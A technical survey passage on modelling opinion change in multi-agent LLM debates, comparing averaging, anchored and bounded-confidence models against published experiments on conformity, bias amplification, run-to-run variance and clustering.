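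How often agents change their answers also depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents changed 12% of their answers and Qwen3-Plus agents changed 74%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. A debate prompt that requests an "updated response" may therefore cause some of the updating.

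A control without peer text doesn't show why an agent follows the text it sees. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) compares wrong answers from named speakers with wrong answers repeated without a speaker. In one test, a single repeated answer without a speaker changed the model's answer 91.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for a single named speaker. An equation for predicting a debate can count both effects as influence from the messages, but calling that influence social pressure requires evidence that the agent responds to its peers and not just to the repeated words.

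### When conformity magnifies a small bias

The combined update rule cannot make a group more biased than its members. If β is above zero, c is below one, so each round moves the group closer to its end point. Without anchoring, that end point is b, which each agent would also reach alone.

The result can be different if agents choose between two options and are disproportionately likely to follow a majority. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapts a model of magnetism to this case. The two options are −1 and 1, and m is the average choice. In slightly simplified notation, the expected average after the next round is:

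m(t+1) = tanh[(λ k m(t) + h) / T]

Here λ is the strength of conformity, k is the number of peers an agent reads, h is the agent's own bias, and T is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. Its slope near zero is about one, so each round multiplies a small majority by about λk/T. When λk/T exceeds roughly one, the majority grows, and Okawa therefore predicts that a small individual bias can become a group norm.

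Suppose h/T is 0.05, so an agent on its own chooses the favoured option 52.5% of the time. If λk/T is 0.5, about 55% of the group ends up choosing that option. If λk/T is 1.5, the figure rises to 94%. In a small group, random variation turns this abrupt threshold into a gradual transition.

Okawa tested the prediction on 11 models. In one task the agents chose between two arbitrary symbols, and in another they assigned work to a man or a woman. Okawa varied h directly by adjusting a bias toward one answer. At low temperatures, even weak biases made groups nearly unanimous, while higher temperatures weakened the effect.

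This pattern could arise without conformity. An agent with h = 0.2 that does not read the other agents chooses its favoured option 60% of the time at T = 1, but 98% of the time at T = 0.1. A group of such agents would look unanimous at the lower temperature. The concern is more serious because Okawa's own estimates of conformity, λ, were negative for the GPT models on the gender task, and no group with a negative λ can cross the threshold.

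Better evidence comes from a test in which Okawa estimated the parameters from groups of three identical agents and used them to predict the choices of a mixed group of GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek. The predictions were close. As the imposed bias varied, the average choice ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in the identical groups but only from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed one, because models with different biases and levels of conformity partly offset one another.

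Strong conformity can also keep a group on the side opposite to its own bias. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, asked one agent at a time to choose between two positions after showing it the choices of all the others. They fitted a similar S-shaped curve to nine models and 100 pairs of positions:

probability of choosing the first position = ½ {1 + tanh[κ(m + h)]}

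Here κ measures conformity, and h is the bias expressed as a lead in the group. If κ = 2 and h = 0.1, a group that starts almost unanimously for the first position settles at about 0.97, while one that starts almost unanimously against it stays near −0.93. At κ = 2, the opposing majority can persist if h is below about 0.27. With a larger bias, the group moves to the side the bias favors.

De Marzo and colleagues observed both outcomes in groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents. Agents choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels always ended up favouring renewables. When the choice was between gender self-identification and biological sex classification, evenly split groups moved toward self-identification, but nearly all groups that started with 90% of agents favouring biological sex classification stayed on that side. For this model, more than 60% of the pairs fell in the region where the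 curve allows an opposing majority to last.

With the values fitted by Probine and colleagues, the combined update rule would bring these groups to almost the same end point. The difference may come from what the agents read. De Marzo and colleagues showed their agents a list of choices and gave them no memory of earlier exchanges, so the majority was the main new information. Probine's agents read a sample of full posts and a reminder of their own stance. A linear bias term may be adequate for those debates but fail when agents see little more than a vote count.

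## Hidden anchors and the prediction of unseen debates

The bias term pulls every agent in a group toward the same opinion. In their diagnosis experiment, Pokharel and Dantu instead give each agent its own "hidden anchor", a set of probabilities that the agent never states. They infer the anchor from how the agent's opinions change, then test whether anchors fitted to some debates can predict another debate. The anchors clearly improved predictions for only one of the three language models they tested.

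### A separate anchor for each agent

The three agents in a debate all run on the same model (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B or gpt-oss-20b) and see the same symptoms. They form a directed ring, so each agent reads the answers of one other agent, and the third agent reads its answers. Each agent first answers alone, then revises its probabilities five times. For each revision, it sees its own last answer and that of the agent it reads, with short explanations.

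There are ten cases, each with a different correct disease, and each model debates each case three times. The three debates begin with identical prompts and differ only because the model samples different words under different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices.

If agent i reads agent j, the update rule is:

x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + α [x_j(t) − x_i(t)] + β_i [b_i − x_i(t)]

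The α term pulls the agent toward its neighbour's opinion, and the β_i term pulls it toward its own anchor, b_i. If β_i is zero, only averaging remains, and the rule is DeGroot's. If b_i is the agent's first opinion, x_i(0), the rule is Friedkin and Johnsen's.

In one Llama debate about COVID, all three agents began with a belief of about 0.60 in the right diagnosis and ended at 0.93. Both classical models predict almost no movement, because averaging nearly identical opinions hardly changes them and a pull toward the first opinion cannot raise them. The anchor may therefore have to differ from the first opinion. With β = 0.34, the average estimate for Llama, an anchor of 0.98 would raise the belief from 0.60 to 0.73 in one round and to 0.93 after five.

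As with the bias term, the fit gives only the product β_i b_i, so the researchers divide it by the estimate of β_i to get the anchor b_i. An error in that estimate can produce an impossible probability. If the product for one disease is 0.306, a β_i of 0.34 gives an anchor of 0.90, but a β_i of 0.30 gives 1.02. The researchers therefore project the anchors onto valid lists of probabilities, which they acknowledge introduces a further bias.

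### Predicting the third debate

For each case, Pokharel and Dantu fitted the three rules to two debates and predicted the changes in the third, holding out each debate in turn. This is harder than the test by Abedini and colleagues, who forecast later rounds of a debate from its earlier ones.

On the debates used for fitting, the hidden-anchor rule had the highest R² for all three models, between 0.61 and 0.86. This was expected, because the other two rules are special cases of it and its three anchors, each with a probability for each of 42 diseases, add 126 numbers to fit. The result was different on the unseen debates, for which the table shows the average R² on changes in opinion over the ten cases.

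| Language model | DeGroot | Friedkin-Johnsen | Hidden anchors | Cases that hidden anchors predicted best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 8 of 10 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 7 of 10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 | 2 of 10 |

For Llama, the improvement is large. Even with the much lower COVID score from Pokharel and Dantu's separate analysis, Llama's average would be 0.35. For Qwen, the hidden anchors improved the score in more cases than they lowered it, but the drops on allergy, COVID and AIDS were large enough to cancel the gains.

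The score for gpt-oss is negative because R² has no lower limit. R² is one minus the ratio of the squared prediction error to the squared error of always guessing the average change. On the COVID case the score was −9.43, so the rule's typical error was about 3.2 times that of guessing the average. The error could still be small in absolute terms. If the real changes typically differ from their average by only 0.01, an error of 0.032 would produce this score. Without the COVID case, the average for hidden anchors would be 0.00, compared with 0.14 for DeGroot, so this one failure does not explain the whole result.

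Pokharel and Dantu's scores do not support their interpretation that the gpt-oss agents are anchored to their first opinions. DeGroot averaging, which has no anchor, predicted seven of the ten gpt-oss cases best, while Friedkin-Johnsen, which adds a pull toward the first opinion, predicted only one best. Adding that pull did not improve the average for any of the three models. The prompts repeated each agent's previous answer but not its first one, unlike the debates in which He and colleagues kept the first message in view.

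### What the Llama result supports

The Llama result is good evidence for a pull toward something other than the agents' starting opinions, but weaker evidence that each agent has its own anchor. The three agents are copies of one model with the same instructions and the same symptoms, and the random sampling that distinguishes them changes with the seed. Agent 1 therefore seems unlikely to carry a private belief from one debate to the next that agent 2 lacks. A single bias shared by all agents, as in the rule Probine and colleagues fitted, would need a third as many anchor values and might predict equally well. Pokharel and Dantu's comparison does not include it.

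The comparison also lacks a rule with anchors but no neighbours, so the Llama score does not show that reading another agent's diagnosis mattered. The estimates of α provide some evidence that it did, since the confidence interval excluded zero in 73% of Llama debates, 53% of Qwen debates and 50% of gpt-oss debates.

The estimates for individual anchors are much less certain, and many of the intervals for β included zero. Their median width was 0.61 for Llama, 1.06 for Qwen and 1.15 for gpt-oss, while the average estimates were only 0.34 to 0.36. Pokharel and Dantu conclude that all three models have anchors of about equal strength, but with intervals this wide, the strengths could differ considerably. The researchers also fitted early and late rounds separately to see whether the anchors moved during a debate, but there were too few rounds to tell.

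The third debate is about the same case as the other two, so the fitted rule provides no anchor for an eleventh disease. Even when a rule has no hidden anchor, its parameters may vary between questions. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* reports that the Friedkin-Johnsen parameters of GPT-5.4 Mini agents differ across MMLU-Pro questions. A forecaster would then have to predict the parameters from the question before predicting the debate.

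### Beliefs that rise above every starting value

Pokharel and Dantu define an escape as any agent's belief in the right diagnosis leaving the range of the three starting beliefs. This cannot happen in either classical model. The table shows the escapes alongside the fitted anchors and the accuracy of the debates. A group is accurate if its average final opinion ranks the right disease first.

| | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3 32B | gpt-oss-20b |
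|---|---|---|---|
| Median distance of anchors beyond the starting range | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average size of the escape | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Debates with an escape of more than 0.10 | 77% | 23% | 27% |
| Accurate debates | 43% | 57% | 57% |

The models differ mainly in where their anchors lie. Llama's anchors are far outside the range of starting opinions, and its agents often move out of that range toward them. The other two models' anchors are close to the range. The researchers inferred the anchors from these same movements, so the anchors and the movements are not independent evidence.

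The difference between the models also depends on how large a rise counts as an escape. With a tolerance of 0.02 instead of 0.10, all three models escape in about 75% of debates. Chance alone could produce a similar rate. Each debate has three starting beliefs and 15 later ones. If all 18 were independent draws from the same distribution, the highest would be a later belief 83% of the time. Real answers are not independent, because agents see their previous ones, but small escapes are still weak evidence against averaging. The larger escapes in the Llama debates are harder to attribute to chance, although Pokharel and Dantu chose the 0.10 tolerance by hand.

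Escaping did not make the groups more accurate. Llama groups had the most escapes but the lowest accuracy. Their percentages correspond to 23 debates with an escape and 13 accurate ones, so in at least ten debates an agent's belief in the right disease rose well above every starting value, but the group still ranked a different disease first at the end. This can happen because a debate counts as an escape even if only one agent's belief rises that far in only one round, and the rise may be temporary or too small to overtake the belief in a wrong disease.

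Agents may also become more confident as they talk. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), pairs of different models argued opposite sides, and their average estimate of their own chance of winning rose from 72.9% to 83.3% over the debate. The two sides cannot both be that likely to win, so growing confidence need not reflect better judgement. If rising confidence caused the escapes, the probability of a wrong favourite should also climb out of the starting range, but Pokharel and Dantu counted escapes only for the right diagnosis.

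Their experiment also lacks a control in which agents revise their answers without seeing a neighbour's response. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* includes such a control. Its GPT-4o agents were initially right 36.9% of the time on questions that had divided them. Reconsidering alone raised this to 42.2%, and reading the other agents' answers and reasoning raised it to 45.9%, so more than half of the improvement required no input from peers.

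### How much identical debates differ

Every rule so far gives the same forecast for the same starting opinions and parameters. Real debates with the same starting point can end differently, which limits how accurate any such forecast can be. Mascagni, Agosta and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Modeling Multi-Agent LLM Debates Through Damped Ordinary Differential Equations* by running most debates 50 times for 40 rounds each.

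The researchers chose options that a model should have little reason to prefer, such as the left or right hand, and assigned a different one to each agent. Some debates also included an option that no agent started with. A classifier labelled each reply by the option it supported. For two-agent debates, they placed the two assigned options and a third alternative at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1. A debate's position is the average of the corners that its replies have supported so far. For three-agent debates, they used a square in the same way.

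The spread at a given turn is √(S_x² + S_y²), where S_x and S_y are the standard deviations of the two coordinates across the repeated runs. The table shows how it changed from turn 2 to the end.

| Language model | Two agents, two options | Two agents, three options | Three agents, three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.21 to 0.12 | 0.27 to 0.10 | 0.09 to 0.09 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.20 to 0.14 | 0.22 to 0.13 | 0.08 to 0.05 |
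| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.35 to 0.25 | 0.31 to 0.15 | 0.14 to 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.42 to 0.16 | 0.25 to 0.06 | 0.08 to 0.03 |

A forecast that uses only the assigned stances is the same for all 50 runs, so its root-mean-square error is smallest when it predicts their average position. That minimum error equals the spread, which for Llama 3.2 1B with two options is 0.25 at the end of the debate. A forecast that also used the first few replies could have a lower error.

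The spread measures how much the final result varies between runs, not how much the agents disagree. If two agents defended opposite hands for 40 rounds in every run, every run would end at the midpoint and the spread would be zero. If the agents always agreed at once, on the left hand in half of the runs and on the right in the other half, the spread would be 0.5.

A falling spread also doesn't prove that the debates converge, because each position is a running average. If every reply were an independent draw with fixed odds, the spread would still shrink with the inverse square root of the number of replies, to 22% of its turn-2 value by turn 40. In the two-option debates, 38% to 71% of the turn-2 spread remained, so runs that drifted apart early tended to stay apart.

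Mascagni and colleagues summarize each curve with the equation of a damped spring, where s is the spread, s′ its rate of change and s″ the change in that rate:

s″ + a s′ + b s = c

The coefficient b pulls the spread toward a resting level of c/b, and the coefficient a damps the movement. If a² is less than 4b, the spread overshoots this level and rebounds before it settles. The three-agent debates of Gemma 3 4B showed the clearest rebound. For Gemma 3 12B with two options, the damping was strong enough that the spread declined steadily toward 0.135.

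The fits are close, with an R² of at least 0.93 for every curve in the table. But each fit has five free parameters, the researchers chose its starting turn separately for each model, and running averages produce smooth curves that are easy to fit. The researchers present the equation as a description of these curves and make no causal claim for it. It describes how far apart a set of runs will be but not which way a particular run will go.

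### Small changes that grow

In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) removed random variation by making the model always choose its most probable next token. They had committees of five Qwen2.5-7B agents discuss policy choices for 20 rounds. On a fixed computer set-up, repeated runs were identical. They then reworded or reformatted each scenario in 19 ways that preserved its meaning. The committees' average preferences moved apart over the rounds in nearly all of the 12 scenarios, and the final recommendation often changed. When the agents judged without discussion, their decisions were often less sensitive to the wording.

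On commercial services, even the same wording gave different results. Shimao and colleagues repeated a health-policy debate among GPT-4.1 mini agents at a temperature of 0, a setting that should make the output nearly deterministic. The distance between runs grew at a fitted rate of 0.022 a round, or about 46% between rounds 3 and 20. In a committee of different models the rate was 0.095, enough to multiply the distance by five over the same rounds.

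The combined update rule cannot produce this growth on its own. If two runs have the same parameters, the bias term cancels out and each agent's difference between the runs is a weighted average of earlier differences, so the largest difference can never exceed the largest initial one. To reproduce the growth, the rule needs random shocks in each round, or weights that respond to what the agents write. Rewording the scenario might also change the bias term, which would give the two debates different end points from the start.

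In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) traced such differences to single tokens. They altered the model's internal state when its two most probable next tokens were close in probability, and the largest alteration was as big as the state itself. The text changed within ten tokens in 11.8% of these trials, and in none of the trials in which one token was far ahead. More than half of the changes came from the largest alteration, and without it the rate was 6.0%. They then let the committee continue from 15 of the altered texts. The wording stayed different in all 15, but the agents' preferences or the decision changed in only four, and the final decision in three. Because the researchers selected these cases, the figures cannot be used to estimate how often a single token changes the outcome of an ordinary debate.

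Shorter memories made the debates more predictable. When Shimao and colleagues showed each agent only the last three arguments instead of the last 15, the distance between runs grew more slowly in all four scenarios they tested.

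## Bounded confidence and persistent clusters

In the combined update rule, an agent gives a peer the same weight whether the two nearly agree or hold opposite views. In the Hegselmann-Krause model, however, agents give weight only to opinions near their own, so a group can split into lasting clusters even if no agent has an anchor or a bias. Language-model agents can behave this way when prompted to, but there is little evidence that they do so otherwise.

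### Averaging only nearby opinions

In each round, agent i's new opinion is the plain average of all the opinions within the confidence threshold ε of its own:

x_i(t+1) = (1/|N_i(t)|) × Σ x_j(t), summed over the agents j in N_i(t)

Here N_i(t) is the set of agents, including agent i, whose opinions differ from x_i(t) by at most ε, and |N_i(t)| is their number.

Suppose that all three agents in the running example read one another. They start at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4.

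| Threshold ε | After one round | After two rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 | Three clusters |
| 0.25 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 | Two clusters |
| 0.55 | 0.65, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.483, 0.483, 0.483 | Consensus |

At ε = 0.25, agents 2 and 3 are close enough to influence each other and both move to 0.3, while agent 1 has no other agent within range and stays at 0.9. At ε = 0.55, agents 1 and 2 are still too far apart to influence each other directly, but both average their opinions with agent 3's, which moves agent 1 to 0.65 and agent 2 to 0.3. In the second round, all three agents are within range of one another, so they compute the same average.

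The group's mean falls from 0.5 to 0.483 in that case because agent 3 averages three opinions while the others average two. Lorenz (2007) notes in his survey *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* that the model preserves the mean when the starting opinions are symmetric around it, but not in general.

### When the process stops

If every agent can read every other agent, a gap wider than ε between two adjacent opinions never closes. The agents on each side average only among themselves, so none can move into the gap. Once the opinions on one side span at most ε, those agents all compute the same average and agree in the next round.

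The process provably stops after a finite number of rounds, with any two final opinions either identical or more than ε apart. DeGroot averaging usually approaches agreement without reaching it. On a scale from 0 to 1, k clusters need k − 1 gaps wider than ε, so (k − 1)ε must be less than 1. This allows at most four clusters at ε = 0.25 and at most two at ε = 0.55.

The number of clusters therefore tends to fall as ε grows, though not always. Lorenz reports that in one large-population version of the model, lowering ε first splits the group in two and then, over a range of still lower values, restores consensus.

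Agents may also have different thresholds, for instance if they run on different language models. Suppose agent 1 has a threshold of 0.25 and the other two have 0.75. Agent 1 then influences agents 2 and 3, but they don't influence it at first. Their opinions move from 0.5 to 0.63 to 0.72, which is within 0.25 of agent 1's opinion. All three then settle at 0.78, far above the group's starting mean of 0.5, because the least open agent 1 pulled the others toward its opinion before they could affect it.

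### Sparse networks

In the original running example, agents 1 and 3 do not read each other, so agent 1 reads only agent 2. Their opinions are 0.7 apart, which exceeds the threshold ε = 0.55, so agent 1 stays at 0.9 while the others meet at 0.3. The three agents need a threshold of 0.6 to agree on this network, compared with 0.5 when everyone reads everyone.

Large networks show the same effect if every agent must agree, but the effect reverses if one opinion only has to dominate. Schawe, Fontaine and Hernández (2021), in *The bridges to consensus*, separated these two criteria in simulations of up to 262,144 agents whose starting opinions were spread evenly from 0 to 1. When every agent can see every other, a dominant cluster forms above ε ≈ 0.19. On a square grid, the threshold is 0.175 with four neighbours per agent and 0.055 with 20. On random networks with an average of ten neighbours,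 the estimated threshold for very large groups was indistinguishable from zero.

The threshold for unanimity moves the other way, to about 0.5, on networks where the number of neighbours stays fixed as the group grows. The difference comes from stragglers, agents with no neighbour whose opinion is close enough to influence them. With ε = 0.2, an agent at 0.95 listens only to opinions above 0.75. If it has four neighbours with random opinions, there is a 32% chance that none is in that range at the start. In a fully connected group of thousands, at least one other agent would almost certainly be in range.

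Schawe and colleagues attribute the fact that a dominant cluster forms more easily on sparse networks to bridges, which are links between agents in different clusters. On a sparse network, opinions change slowly and unevenly, so agents with intermediate views can remain long enough to connect groups whose opinions would otherwise have moved too far apart to influence each other. In a fully connected group, clusters form quickly and intermediate views disappear.

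These thresholds describe very large groups and only roughly apply to a debate among a few dozen agents. The spacing theorem also fails on sparse networks. If agents with opinions 0.1 and 0.2 are connected only through an agent with opinion 0.9, and ε is 0.3, no agent ever changes its opinion, so two of the final opinions are only 0.1 apart.

### Pairwise meetings and gradual fading

Guillaume Deffuant, Gérard Weisbuch and colleagues proposed a version in which one randomly chosen pair of agents meets at a time. If their opinions are within ε of each other, both move to the midpoint. Otherwise, neither moves. Each meeting preserves the group's mean opinion. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes how clusters emerge gradually and either merge, if ε is large enough, or end up too far apart to interact.

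The order of the meetings can decide which of these happens. In the running example with ε = 0.55, if agents 1 and 3 meet first, both move to 0.65, which is within reach of agent 2, and the group converges on 0.5. If agents 2 and 3 meet first, both move to 0.3, and agent 1 stays 0.6 away, permanently out of reach. The two outcomes are equally likely. Two runs of a pairwise debate could therefore end differently even if the agents followed the rule exactly.

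A sharp cut-off is probably too crude for agents that read text, so influence might fade with the distance between opinions. Probine and colleagues fitted a rule that does this with the factor exp(−γ|x_i − x_j|). At γ = 1.4, for example, a neighbour one unit away counts about a quarter as much as one with an identical opinion.

This term also differs from a confidence threshold because the total weight on the neighbours is a separate parameter that stays the same however far away they are. Suppose agent 1, at 0.9, gives a total weight of 0.1 to neighbours at 0.2 and 0.4, with γ = 10. It gives 88% of that weight to the nearer neighbour, but still moves a tenth of the way toward their weighted average. A Hegselmann-Krause agent with ε = 0.25 would not move. The term can therefore be used to test which neighbours count more, but not whether an agent stops listening when all of them disagree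 with it.

### Agents told to discount distant opinions

The best-known result in favour of the Hegselmann-Krause model comes from *Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and colleagues, 2024). Probine and colleagues summarize it as showing that the model describes the single-step behaviour of networked agents well. However, the experiment was meant to test whether language models follow a simulation's instructions about social behaviour.

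Ju and colleagues described the intended behaviour in the prompts and used DeGroot averaging and the Hegselmann-Krause model as references. Each reference model gives a definite next opinion for any set of current opinions, so the researchers could measure how far an agent's answer was from it. How closely the answers matched depended heavily on the prompt. A good match shows that an agent can follow an instruction to disregard distant views, but not that it would disregard them without being told to.

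An earlier study, *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), compared agents with and without such an instruction. Without it, groups moved toward consensus on the scientifically accurate answer. Opinions fragmented when the researchers prompted the agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing view. Chuang and colleagues regarded the default behaviour as a drawback because they wanted to simulate people who resist the scientific consensus on issues such as climate change.

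The contrast partly supports the theory, because discounting contrary opinions did produce clusters. But it also suggests that the models did little discounting without the prompt. The direction of the default consensus suggests that the agents shared a tendency toward accurate answers. This tendency acts like the bias term and could bring agents into agreement whether or not they were influenced by peers with distant opinions.

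*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, compared agents with people directly. In the study, 2,832 people in the United States discussed 107 topics in groups of four. Each person talked to each of the other three in turn and reported a private opinion before and after. The researchers then built an agent for each participant from that person's demographic details, initial opinion and first post, and had the agents hold the same discussions.

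Without further training, the agent groups converged much more strongly than the human groups. Training on the human conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it. A small confidence threshold would keep some agents' opinions apart, but strong convergence does not rule out a large threshold.

### A like-mindedness term that hardly matters

Probine and colleagues looked for the effect in agents that were not instructed to favour similar opinions. For three combinations of model and topic, the one-step fitting error changed by at most about 1% across the range of γ they tried. On held-out runs, adding the distance term changed the errors by a few percent at most for rules without a bias term, and made no measurable difference for rules with a bias term.

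The estimates of γ vary widely. For Llama agents, γ was zero on climate change and gun control but reached 75, the upper limit of the search, on vaccines. Taken literally, these values mean that the Llama agents ignored distance in opinion on the first two topics and were influenced almost only by the neighbour closest in opinion on vaccines. For Gemma agents, γ ranged from 0.34 on gun control to 4.4 on vaccines. A neighbour whose opinion was one unit away would count 71% as much as one with the same opinion on gun control, and 1% as much on vaccines.

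These numbers mean little, because the agents gave their neighbours so little weight in total. For Gemma on vaccines that weight was 0.016, so even if distance shifted the neighbours' weighted average by a whole unit, the agent's next opinion would change by only 0.016. The typical one-step prediction error in a separate set of Gemma runs on the same topic was about 0.12, large enough to hide such an effect. Probine and colleagues therefore describe γ as weakly identified under their protocol.

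Giving the rule more freedom by estimating a full weight matrix for those separate Gemma runs did not help. With that matrix, the distance term reduced the fitting error by 1% but raised the error in the predicted mean on held-out runs from 0.192 to 0.213.

### How a threshold can disappear over a whole run

Ju and colleagues' result does not contradict that of Probine and colleagues, since only Ju and colleagues gave their agents the bounded-confidence rule. But even agents with a genuine threshold could produce both a good one-step fit and a negligible effect over a whole run, because a shared bias can bring their opinions within the threshold before the debate ends.

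Suppose the three agents read one another. In each round, an agent's new opinion is 0.7 times the average of the opinions it listens to, plus 0.3 times a bias term of 0.8. The table compares agents with a threshold of 0.25 with agents that listen to everyone.

| | Agent 1, with threshold | Agents 2 and 3, with threshold | Group mean, with threshold | All agents, without threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
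| Start | 0.900 | 0.200 and 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.900, 0.200 and 0.400 |
| Round 1 | 0.870 | 0.450 | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| Round 2 | 0.849 | 0.555 | 0.653 | 0.653 |
| Round 3 | 0.834 | 0.629 | 0.697 | 0.697 |
| Round 4 | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.728 |

In the first round, the threshold strongly affects agent 1, whose opinion would fall to 0.59 without it. A one-step test on individual agents would easily detect this effect. By round four, the two groups are identical because the bias has drawn all the agents within 0.25 of one another.

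The group mean is the same in every round, so comparing predicted and observed means would never reveal the threshold. Bounded confidence does not always preserve the mean, but its effect on the mean is often small. The spread of opinions is more informative, but only in the early rounds, when the agents are still far apart. With the bias weights of 0.17 to 0.37 that Probine and colleagues estimated, a debate of ten intervals contains few such rounds.

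The example also shows that a threshold alone cannot keep clusters apart if the agents share a bias. Two clusters that ignore each other still drift toward the same b unless something else, such as an anchor, holds them in place.

### Groups separated by the network

Agents may also have few opportunities to hear a distant opinion. Cau and colleagues studied this by controlling how often links connected agents that started on opposite sides, using a parameter h for the preference for linking within one's own side. At h = 0, new agents link only to the other side; at 0.5, they have no preference; and at 1, they link only to their own side.

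Groups of 100 agents debated the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about whether a ship remains the same ship after the crew has replaced all its parts. Each agent started by strongly agreeing or strongly disagreeing that it does. Over 100 iterations, pairs of neighbours debated, and an agent could accept, reject or ignore its partner's view. The table shows the results for agents running on Llama 3.2 3B.

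| Start (disagree/agree) | Links only across sides, h = 0 | No or moderate own-side preference, h = 0.5 to 0.75 | Links only within sides, h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | Rapid shift to moderate agreement | Slower, more variable shift to moderate agreement | Several opinions coexist |
| 70/30 | Agreement most common, but no consensus | Several moderate and negative opinions coexist | Both extreme groups largely remain |
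| 90/10 | Agreement most common | Mostly disagreement | Strong disagreement remains most common |

More contact between the sides thus led to more movement, and separation preserved the original groups. Gemma 3 4B agents, however, kept almost exactly the split they started with at every value of h, even when all their neighbours were on the other side.

The Llama results are evidence against a narrow confidence threshold. At the start, opponents were at opposite ends of the seven-point scale, so agents with such a threshold would have ignored every opponent. Instead, many Llama agents left the extremes within 20 iterations when cross-group links were common. In individual debates, Llama agents also moved toward their partner more often when the two were on different sides of the scale than when they were on the same side.

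Part of that last difference comes from the program, which prevents any change when two partners hold the same opinion. Such pairs occur only within a side, so they lower the rate of change there. The same rule makes the movement at h = 1 puzzling, because agents that meet only partners with identical opinions should never change. A few links between the sides, perhaps from the small network the program starts with, may have started the movement.

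The Gemma agents could have a narrow confidence threshold, but they could also be rejecting every opponent. All the agents started at the ends of the scale, where a rejection cannot move them further from their partner, so an agent that rejected every opponent would stay put, just like one that ignored them. The "IGNORE" option would best indicate bounded confidence, but its meaning is unclear. The prompt's wording has the agent declare whether it will "IGNORE" its own original opinion, while the program treats that answer as ignoring the partner.

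In a second set of runs, Cau and colleagues told the agent that opened each debate how opinions were distributed among its neighbours, and this time the Gemma agents moved. In the 70/30 groups with low h, most agents ended up agreeing, although the majority had started out strongly disagreeing. Agents from both models were very likely to move toward a partner on the other side when most of their neighbours held opinions closer to the partner's. The distance between the two partners was the same as before, so a fixed distance limit cannot explain why the Gemma agents had not moved earlier.

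These findings come from one topic, two small models and a single network for each value of h, but they show that clusters can depend on who meets whom even when agents readily respond to opponents.

### What else leaves clusters

Persistent clusters are weak evidence of bounded confidence because agents that listen to everyone can also remain apart. This happens when agents are anchored, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, or have different built-in opinions. Pokharel and Dantu proposed a separate anchor for each agent, and a group that combines several language models could easily have different biases.

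Suppose two agents run on a model biased toward 0.9 and two on a model biased toward 0.3. Each agent gives a weight of 0.7 to the average of all four opinions, which count equally, and 0.3 to its own bias. The average settles at 0.6, and the agents end in two clusters at 0.69 and 0.51. An observer who assumed the Hegselmann-Krause model would wrongly conclude that ε must be below 0.18, since otherwise the clusters would have merged.

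The same ambiguity affects a finding by He and colleagues from a group of five different models. After fitting DeGroot averaging, they described influence as "proximity-driven", with agents at the extremes interacting selectively and those in between mediating. But each model had only one starting stance, so an agent that gave a distant peer little weight may have been responding to that model's style or arguments, not to the distance between their stances. Repeating the experiment with the stances swapped among the models would help separate the two explanations.

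### Measuring influence at different distances

A direct test would vary only the distance between the speaker's and listener's opinions. The experimenter would give the listener the same starting opinion each time, show it one message from a speaker at a chosen position, and measure how far the listener's opinion moved. Dividing the move by the distance gives the realized weight. Averaging predicts the same weight at every distance, the Hegselmann-Krause model predicts a drop to zero beyond ε, and the smooth version predicts a gradual decline.

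A listener's own drift can look like bounded confidence unless it is subtracted first. Suppose a listener at 0.3 rises by 0.02 when it reconsiders alone and, apart from this drift, gives every speaker a weight of 0.2.

| Speaker's opinion | Distance | Observed move | Apparent weight | Weight after subtracting drift | Weight expected with ε = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
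| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0 |

The apparent weight falls by almost half as the distance grows, although the true weight is constant. Testing speakers on the other side of the listener would reveal the mistake, because the same drift would then lower the apparent weight, especially at short distances. A listener that moves away from the speaker has a negative weight, which none of the three models allows.

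The messages must also be comparable. An agent told to be strongly against a proposal will probably write differently from one that leans against it, so the effect of distance could be confused with that of tone or argument quality. Messages that contain only a number avoid this, but they leave out the arguments that matter in most debates. Researchers can instead show the same message to listeners with different starting opinions, which varies the distance without changing the text.

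An experimenter should measure an agent's opinion separately from what it writes to the others. *On the Convergence of an Opinion–Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (Song, Fontan and colleagues, 2026) studies a variant of the Hegselmann-Krause model in which agents observe one another's actions but not their opinions, and each action is a compromise between the agent's opinion and the group's average action. Suppose two agents hold opinions of 0.1 and 0.9, too far apart to influence each other's opinions, and each gives equal weight to its own opinion and the group's average action. Their actions are then 0.3 and 0.7. An experimenter who scored only the actions would see half the real disagreement and might conclude that the agents had influenced each other's opinions.

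## Overshoot, repulsion and polarization

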